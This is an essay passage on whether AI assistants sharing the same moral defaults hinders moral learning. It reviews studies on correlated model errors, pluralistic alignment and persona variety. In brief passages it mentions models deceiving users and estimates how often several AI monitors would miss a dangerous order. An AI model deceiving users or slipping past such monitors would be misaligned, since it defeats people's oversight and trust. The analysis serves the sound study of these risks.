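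Hedden and Raghavan add that variety in people's tastes or circumstances can produce exploration without anyone intending it. Banihashem and colleagues are more cautious, because the known results of this kind depend on very strong assumptions. People's situations must differ widely, and results in one situation must be informative about others. A daughter with a spare room and a part-time job may keep her mother at home whatever an assistant suggests. If that goes well, Helen may learn little from it, because she has two young sons and perhaps no spare room.

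People who face a choice several times might also explore for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied this possibility in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, motivated partly by people who make repeated attempts at a task with an AI. They found that the group as a whole still typically explores too little. One exception is when results are certain, each person gets two attempts and only the better one counts. The first person then tries both options, and everyone learns which is better. But Helen can't both keep her mother at home for two years and move her now, then choose the better outcome.

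In all these models, everyone can see how the dissenters fared. Online reviews come close to this, but most families don't publish an account of a parent's last years. A shared default may also leave fewer dissenters to learn from.

A simulation of scientific research suggests that it helps if some people don't use AI at all. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated researchers 20 yes-or-no choices about methods and beliefs, where the benefit of each choice depended on others. Researchers could change one choice at random, copy a colleague or ask an AI for help with four choices at once. In one version, everyone had an AI that shared parts of the most successful researchers' solutions, and the community improved quickly but settled on a worse solution in the long run. When researchers consulted AI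 very often, the best results came from a community where only half had access. The half with AI made rapid early gains while the other half kept searching.

Exploration alone may not be enough, however. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), AI agents that could see which options were working well for others soon converged on those and stopped trying the rest. Even when made to explore independently first, they did not reliably outperform agents that learned alone. They also had to weigh their own findings against those of others, and they did this poorly. Dissenters seem most useful when they persist and let others see their results, but someone still has to weigh those results well.

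### What experience can show about right and wrong

The results of a moral choice are often hard to see. For instance, families notice a mother's broken hip more easily than her loneliness in a home where she has stopped complaining.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that experience can still correct moral views. In the abstract of her lecture *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms by reducing bias or through "experiments in living", we have reason to think the new norms are better, and we need not assume so from the start. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) applies this to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after slavery. People disagreed about what those experiments showed, and freed people's objections to their terms of work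 helped shape how others understood freedom.

According to a summary of Anderson (2015), philosophical arguments such as the Golden Rule largely failed to overcome the biases that racism and inequality supported. If that is right, an assistant that fairly lists the arguments on each side can't replace people who live by different moral views.

But people who share a default may also misread the results in the same way. Suppose keeping a parent at home works out well 60% of the time and moving her into care early works out well 50% of the time, but observers misjudge three cases in ten at random. The apparent success rates are then 54% and 50%. People can still detect the difference, but they need about six times as many cases because the gap has shrunk from ten points to four. Now suppose observers judge early moves correctly but overlook three in ten of the successes at home, because they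 count bruises but not enjoyable afternoons in the garden. Staying at home then seems to succeed only 42% of the time, and more cases will only make people surer of the wrong answer. Variety in how people judge results is therefore as important as variety in how they live.

The model assumes that one option is better, but the argument can apply even if moral questions have no correct answers. It needs only the possibility that people will regret a decision after learning more, and someone who doubts moral truth can still do that. If full reflection would favour neither option, there is no error to prolong and this argument gives no reason for variety. Where different options suit different families, a single default can fail some of them even if it is the best choice on average.

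### A good default against several poor ones

Companies might think hard about a shared default, and it could easily be better than what five isolated groups would work out for themselves. Suppose each group has a 60% chance of finding the better of two views. After some years, the groups compare results, and everyone adopts the better view if at least one group holds it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

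In that case, separation is worse than a shared default at first but better later. The table shows how long the benefits must last to make up for ten years of separation if nobody ever corrects the shared default.

| Chance that the shared default is right | Years after the comparison until separation breaks even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 33 |
| 95% | 88 |
| 99% | Never |

These figures favour separation in some ways. They leave out that real groups make related mistakes and don't all give up their views after one comparison, and they treat a mistaken shared default as permanent. Even so, for a default with an 80% chance of being right, the benefits of variety make up for its earlier harm within about a decade of the comparison. For one with a 99% chance, variety isn't worth the harm people suffer in the meantime. The case for variety on a question therefore depends on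 how much confidence the present answer deserves.

### Telling consensus from monoculture

Agreement among models can be very weak evidence that their answer is right if their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates, so thirty such estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) identifies the worst case, in which all the models give the same wrong answer and their agreement doesn't reveal the error.

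These studies used questions with known answers. For moral questions, a useful test is whether the models would still agree if they had developed independently, with different text, raters and principles. If they would, the agreement looks more like a justified consensus. It is a monoculture if they agree only because of what they share, even if the view happens to be correct.

Slavery shows that this test needs care. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* observes that philosophers disagree about whether moral progress exists, but agree that abolition would be an example of it. Today's models provide little independent evidence that slavery was wrong, since they learned from a world that had already condemned it. A model trained only on the writings of eighteenth-century slave owners might well defend it. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000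 Hours podcast, argues that abolition was far from inevitable. If he is right, a different history could have produced models with different views on slavery.

Independence alone would not have exposed the error either. Many societies with little contact accepted slavery, and in each, the people who benefited had more say than the people they enslaved, so their separately developed views shared a bias. The test should therefore be what separately developed models would conclude if they could also learn from the people a practice harms. On slavery, they could draw on the testimony of people who had been enslaved and on what happened when several societies ended it. They would very probably still agree that slavery is wrong, so companies have no reason to vary this default.

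The treatment of farmed animals is less settled. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from six families on 1,003 statements, such as one praising a new jacket made of pig skin. The models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often (49%), followed by hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%).

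The model families differed in how much they condemned overall, from around a fifth of statements for some Claude models to 53% for one Llama model. More capable models were not consistently more critical. But the families largely agreed on which uses were worse and for which animals, and their ranking of uses roughly follows Western norms. An animal's capacity to suffer doesn't depend on local customs such as wearing fur, so this ranking probably owes much to shared culture and might not appear in models trained independently.

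That doesn't prove that eating meat is wrong. Claude also wrote the statements, and the models are now old. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) adds that text-based tests like this one can't show whether models take animals into account when they act for a user. But an error here would be unusually hard to correct, because animals can't describe their side of the experiment or dispute how people interpret it.

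People may have too little experience with a newly contested question to apply the test at all. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a conversation between the AI safety researcher known as Davidad and a critic, includes a disagreement about choosing embryos by their genes. Davidad thinks it is good to offer parents this option if nobody is forced to use it and it increases human genetic diversity, though he might restrict it until everyone has a basic level of prosperity. His critic is more worried about how a society could come to trust the criteria for choosing future people's genes.

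If every assistant told prospective parents that selecting a child's traits was simply a personal choice, that might be right, but the models' agreement would be poor evidence for it. The children, who have the most at stake, would be too young to comment for years, and some effects might appear only after many parents had chosen the same traits. A shared default could establish habits before anyone had learned much about these effects, so variety among models would help more here than in the other two cases.

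### Whether capable models have found what is good

Davidad has a more optimistic explanation of why models agree. He thinks that some time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped what it means to be good, instead of merely reflecting human values. In his view, the most efficient way to become very capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. Models would then converge for the same reason that separate civilisations might discover the same mathematics.

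*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how models internally represent six kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and loyalty. The relationships between these concerns were consistent across models of different designs and sizes, and took shape early in training on general text. However, similar training text could have produced this consistency. The models also represented the conflict within a moral dilemma without already resolving it, so two models could share this structure and still reach different verdicts.

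Evidence is mixed on whether models' moral judgments converge as the models become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models clustered more tightly in their moral judgments, but left open whether they were approaching one set of values or just becoming more consistent. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral concerns from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grew with capability.

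Even if capable models did converge, this alone would not show that they had found the truth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which more capable models also made more similar mistakes. Better evidence would be models independently rejecting a moral view common in their training text, for reasons that people accepted after examining them. The results on farmed animals don't appear to show this.

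Davidad's critic argues that it is easier for a model to learn what people think is good than to learn what is good. The critic adds that people who delegate their decisions to models lose evidence they would have gained by deciding for themselves, which is a form of the exploration argument. Davidad concedes that models still often deceive users, and that his own confidence returned partly through talking to models about the question. Despite his optimism, he doesn't want humanity to hand over its decisions, and he thinks some people should remain uninfluenced by language models so they can help judge whether the models' idea of goodness is acceptable.

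### The case for moral diversity and its price

In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992), Amélie Rorty argues that people are better off in a community whose members differ in their values, their priorities and the habits that guide their actions. Members can share general principles while interpreting them differently, and can cooperate without agreeing on why. Rorty accepts that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos. Her emphasis on habits is relevant to AI because assistants with different published principles could still give people the same habits of attention, such as thinking of safety first.

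Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a related case in a draft that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They argue that a society achieves more when some people care most about curing cancer and others about homelessness, and that individuals do better with priorities that suit their temperaments. Some people also act as moral explorers. Most of their unusual ideas will be mistaken, but a few may prove to be real advances, as the first abolitionists' were. Bailey and Nguyen would limit this diversity to exclude Nazis, for example.

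Schwitzgebel thinks moral diversity is also valuable for its own sake. He asks readers to imagine a distant planet that will never affect them, and expects them to hope that its inhabitants hold varied values. One reader replied that it seems odd to want varied decisions when some may be wrong, because getting the answer right should come first. That is a good objection where there is a right answer and people would find it without such variety. Schwitzgebel believes that ethics often has no single best answer, and according to the exploration argument, variety can help people find one where it exists. Neither reply justifies preserving a view after people have good grounds to reject it.

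Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how much diversity would be best by modelling how many people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI, if they differed as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate is between 10,000 and a million. With more powerholders, it is more likely that someone will champion a rare but important moral insight. If one person in 10,000 would do so, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, compared with 63% for a group of 10,000. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to destroy a great deal. Forethought warns that the range depends heavily on guesses, and suspects that the best number is higher.

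The estimate is about powerholders, so it doesn't mean that the world needs 10,000 AI assistants, but the reasoning about rare insights still applies. If only one moral outlook in 10,000 contains an important insight, five companies that each picked an outlook at random would have about a 0.05% chance of including it. The insight is much more likely to come from one of a billion users, if their assistants leave them inclined to pursue it.

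When a moral error is serious, diversity also harms the people who live where the error persists. Britain passed a law to abolish slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, while Brazil kept it until 1888. For those 55 years, anyone could compare the two systems, but only because people in Brazil were still enslaved. A family that keeps a frail mother at home against the usual advice also gives others something to compare. Much less is at stake, but the mother bears most of the risk, so it matters a great deal whether she wants to stay.

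## Ways to vary moral defaults, and what they cost

A company that wants its assistant's moral defaults to vary has to choose how they should vary. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. Under Overton pluralism, a model shows the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it follows whatever values a user gives it. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

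### One question answered three ways

Suppose people ask whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home against her wishes. In an invented survey, 55% say this is acceptable if she is in danger at home, 35% say it is wrong as long as she understands the danger, and 10% say her children should take her in.

| Kind of pluralism | A user who states no values | Ruth, who believes in a duty to parents |
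|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three views | All three views |
| Steerable | The model's usual default | The case for taking her mother in |
| Distributional | One view, drawn with odds of 55, 35 and 10 | One view, drawn with the same odds |

An Overton model shows users rival views, so they have a better chance of noticing a shared error, which weakens the fifth premise. But everyone still gets the same list of views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest building the list by surveying people, grouping their answers and dropping those with too little support. With a 5% cutoff, a view held by 2% of people would be missing from every answer, and new moral ideas usually start with even less support.

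Listing views can also make weak ones look stronger than they are. In the care-home example, a view with 10% support gets a third of the space. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they add that models do this badly. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a moral view is right. Developers can still train models to list several views. An earlier system consulted several models of particular communities and had another model summarise their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce such an answer alone.

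Steerable pluralism weakens the fourth premise, because the answers Ruth and Owen receive reflect more of the differences between them. It doesn't help with points they leave open. It is also hard to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organisation's way of reaching decisions. In one domain, models that differed widely in how closely they followed it produced about equally accurate outputs. Similarly, an assistant could advise Ruth to keep her mother at home because home is safer, when Ruth's reason was duty. A test that checked only its recommendations would count that as a success.

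Distributional pluralism does vary what silent users receive, so it directly addresses the second premise. Post-training seems to work against it. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and Americans' answers to international opinion surveys, where 0 means an identical spread of answers. For a small version of Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 afterwards. Those models are old, but the result fits the later evidence of narrowing.

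A distributional model would repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, unless its developer first ruled some out. The developer must also choose which population the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whether this is everyone, a country or some smaller group. The choice is hard for an assistant with a billion users, and for most open-ended questions nobody has measured how any population would answer.

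*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three kinds treat pluralism as varied output, when the harder problem is how people with different roles and unequal power settle a disagreement. Ruth and her brother could each get an excellent pluralistic answer and still have to decide who gives up a bedroom.

### Sampling values from people

Dynamic Moral Profiling, the prompting method that Russo and colleagues tested on their Reddit dilemmas, is an attempt at distributional pluralism. They counted how often human commenters mentioned each of 60 values and used the counts to build a mix of values for each topic. For each judgment, they drew a short weighted profile from that mix and included it in the model's prompt. A profile might be 50% honesty, 30% respect and 20% child welfare.

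Across all the dilemmas, the average gap between how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable fell from 22 percentage points, for a mixed panel of models, to 8. Russo and colleagues report this as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values fell from 81.6% of the models' mentions to 51.3%, still well above their share of people's mentions.

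The improvement seems to have come from using specific values. Giving models an age and a sex to imitate did not help, nor did profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty.

But the profiles came from the same body of comments as the test's human verdicts, so the experiment shows that a model can reproduce a spread of opinion that someone has already measured. The spread also appears only over many answers to the same question, and users usually read one. Helen would get one answer sampled from a Reddit forum's values, with no sign that the next person would get a different one. Russo and colleagues suggest including several perspectives in one reply instead, which would be a form of Overton pluralism.

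### Combining views into one answer

Companies that want a single answer can still take disagreement more seriously than they would by taking a simple average. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" method, in which a developer estimates how each member of a chosen panel would rate an answer and combines the ratings with an explicit formula.

The formula used to combine jurors' ratings can determine which answer everyone is told, even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose six of ten jurors give answer A a rating of 9 and the other four give it 2, while all ten give answer C a 6. The ordinary average favours A, by 6.2 to 6. Multiplying the ten ratings and taking the tenth root favours C, by 6 to 4.9. Comparing only the lowest rating for each answer also favours C, by 6 to 2.

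*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues that combining people's views can't avoid deep moral commitments. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by their research group, MINT, they argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written principles all fail to give a model's morally controversial answers either enough justification or political legitimacy.

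A jury might make a default more acceptable, but the default would be just as widely shared. If answer C rests on a mistake, the fact that ten jurors are satisfied with it won't help anyone find the mistake.

### Why raters need answers that differ

To learn how people disagree, a developer needs data that shows their disagreements. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the usual way of collecting data hides much of the disagreement.

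They began by surveying nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default. The researchers chose the other three to cover the two ends and the middle of a known difference in values. They focused on two differences: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression, which stresses autonomy, versus "survival", which stresses economic and physical security.

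They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. People's choices centred on the balanced answers and spread out in every direction. In English, all 21 models leaned secular and towards self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way.

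The survey probably overstates how varied people are. If the two differences came up equally often, each person made about seven choices on each. With answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the average of seven random choices typically misses 0.5 by about 0.15, so even people answering at random would look diverse. But chance can't explain why every model leaned the same way. If that lean carried over to advice about parents, the shared default might favour the mother's independence over her safety, the reverse of what the invented assistant told Ruth, Owen and Helen.

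The lean matters for training because raters can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the first kind, raters will rarely have the chance to choose it.

When a model was sampled four times in the usual way, at least one of the four answers was traditional 15% of the time, on average. A model that gave a traditional answer one time in 25 would produce about that result (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Making the choice of words more random did not reliably help.

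Zhang and colleagues then asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the prompt mentioned neither traditional nor survival values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

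They also trained models to favour each of the four values, using different sets of candidate answers. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models trained on the answers that a single model gave when asked for variety won around 70% to 90% of comparisons.

A GPT-4o judge replaced the raters in these training experiments and also scored the results. It made the same mistakes in every condition, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't show that human users would feel better represented.

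Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see which of these prompts divide people. A single rating per prompt would hide that disagreement. The data could weaken the second premise if companies use it to build models with different leanings, but not if they average all the ratings into one score.

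### Several characters from one company

A company could also give the same underlying model several characters, then either let users choose one or assign one to each user. MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. This would weaken the second premise even if the first stayed true.

Wan and Kalman (2025) tested something similar with human writers in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. In an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), AI plot ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike. A similarity score rose by 10.7% for writers who saw one idea and by 8.9% for those who could see five. Those ideas all came from the same prompt, whereas Wan and Kalman had a model write plots as ten invented people, including Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean.

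On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from the original prompt averaged 91 for similarity, and plots from different personas averaged 83. People who saw the personas' plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who had no AI. The sameness in the earlier experiment therefore came at least partly from giving everyone the same prompt.

Wan and Kalman's experiment is better evidence than the other remedies have, because it measured what people produced after using the AI. Russo and colleagues measured only model outputs, and so did Zhang and colleagues when they tested their training method. But Wan and Kalman studied adventure stories set on other planets, and neither their experiment nor the tests on model outputs can show whether varied defaults would leave users' moral views more varied.

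Wan and Kalman's personas also had a single author, ChatGPT, which suggested the traits on which they would differ and then wrote the profiles. Similarly, a company that designs five moral characters will vary only the traits it thinks to vary, and all five may overlook the brother who could help with the mother. By the earlier averaging calculation, five defaults that share most of their errors are barely better than one. MacAskill and Davidson add that some characters may be hard to train, because the original training text may steer models towards a small number of types.

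### Drawing the framing by lot

A simpler approach keeps one character but randomises how it frames its answers. If an answer about a parent has three main considerations, the assistant could randomly pick one of their six possible orders for each user, so that no consideration comes first for everyone. This weakens the second premise only with respect to order, because a consideration missing from the list would be missing from all six versions.

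Hedden and Raghavan suggest that randomisation might give a monoculture some of the benefits of a polyculture. They point out that Google and Netflix already show users some lower-rated results to learn whether the ratings are wrong. Netflix finds out that evening whether someone watched the film, whereas an assistant seldom learns how Helen's mother fared. Unless somebody follows up, random framing adds variety but teaches the company little. If the company does follow up, it is experimenting on families who may not know they are taking part.

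A lottery isn't obviously fair, either. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that can't be shared out, each should get an equal chance of it. That reasoning doesn't apply to good advice, because giving it to Ruth leaves just as much for Owen. If a company believes one framing is better, it has little excuse for giving some users another. With 1.2 million such conversations a week, experimenting on 5% of them would give 60,000 users a week a framing the company thought worse. A lottery is easier to defend when the company has no idea which framing is better, which may be true of many moral questions.

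Random answers could also confuse people. Ruth and her brother might ask the same question, get answers that start with different points, and each cite the assistant against the other. Or Ruth might keep asking until she got an order she liked. Keeping the same random order for each household would prevent some of this, and so would telling users that the order is random.

The law scholar Michal Shur-Ofry argues in *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2023) that AI systems should expose users to multiple options, or at least alert them that other options exist. Neither requires a lottery. A model could easily add that some families start from the parent's wishes, but this may not achieve much. Warnings about bias made no difference in the autocomplete experiments, although those warnings didn't show people an alternative.

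### More models, or several at once

A user could put Helen's question to several companies' models and combine the answers. In theory, pooling algorithms can work very well, but only if they make different mistakes. Russo and colleagues' panel of ten models differed from human judgments by an average of 22 points, and the best single model differed by 23. The 21 models in the training experiment offered no more variety. Pooling today's assistants would mostly repeat their shared lean with more confidence.

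Policies to increase the number of models target the first premise. In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025), the president of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues against any mandatory moral code for general-purpose AI. He wants governments to protect openly available models and be wary of rules that keep new developers out. Only AI doing dangerous professional work, such as surgery or civil engineering, would have to follow its profession's strict code.

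Lehrer describes two existing products with distinct moral outlooks. Magisterium AI gives guidance within Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io draws only on rabbinic sources and won't even recommend a kosher restaurant. Such products do have different authors for their principles, and Ruth might prefer one. But like the imaginary JosephAI, they suit people with firm convictions, not the undecided voter.

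Lehrer also takes the dozens of competing models as a sign that AI is far from uniform today. But the 21 models Zhang and colleagues studied, which included both open and commercial ones, all leaned the same way in English. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a 2026 paper on prediction algorithms, observes that standard training often fails to produce diverse models unless someone deliberately intervenes. More developers would therefore add little moral variety if they all trained their models the same way.

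More models would also be harder to oversee. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. If researchers found that one dominant assistant always left out the sibling, one company could correct it for everyone. With fifty assistants, they would have to find the fault and persuade someone to fix it up to fifty times.

### Where defaults should stay the same

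Variety is dangerous when an attacker needs only one AI character to help, though it lets people seeking moral advice compare many answers and keep the best. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a member of a doomsday cult who orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to make a biological weapon. If a company offers five characters, each with an independent 2% chance of helping with such a plan, someone who can try all five has a 9.6% chance of getting help (1 − 0.98⁵).

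Lehrer argues that variety makes AI safer, because a flaw in a single shared design could spread through billions of systems, while different designs would act as firebreaks. He has a point where systems check one another. If five independent monitors each miss a dangerous order 2% of the time, all five will miss it about three times in a billion. Real monitors share blind spots, so the true figure would be much higher. A company could therefore use the same rule against helping with weapons everywhere but vary how it is enforced, much as computer security specialists vary copies of one program.

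Dhingra observes that safety researchers treat uniform output as a success, while researchers who study how models represent people's values treat it as a failure. Dhingra adds that training for one aim can damage the other. Both aims can apply to a single reply. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, for example, the model should warn against dangerous doses every time but also offer a range of treatments.

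The line between safety and values is harder to draw in Helen's case. Her mother sometimes leaves the gas on, which could kill the neighbours as well, and any assistant should say so. But defaults could reasonably differ on whether keeping her garden and her neighbours of forty years is worth the risk of another fall, because that is a question of values. A cautious company might treat both as safety matters, and every family would then get the same answer on both.
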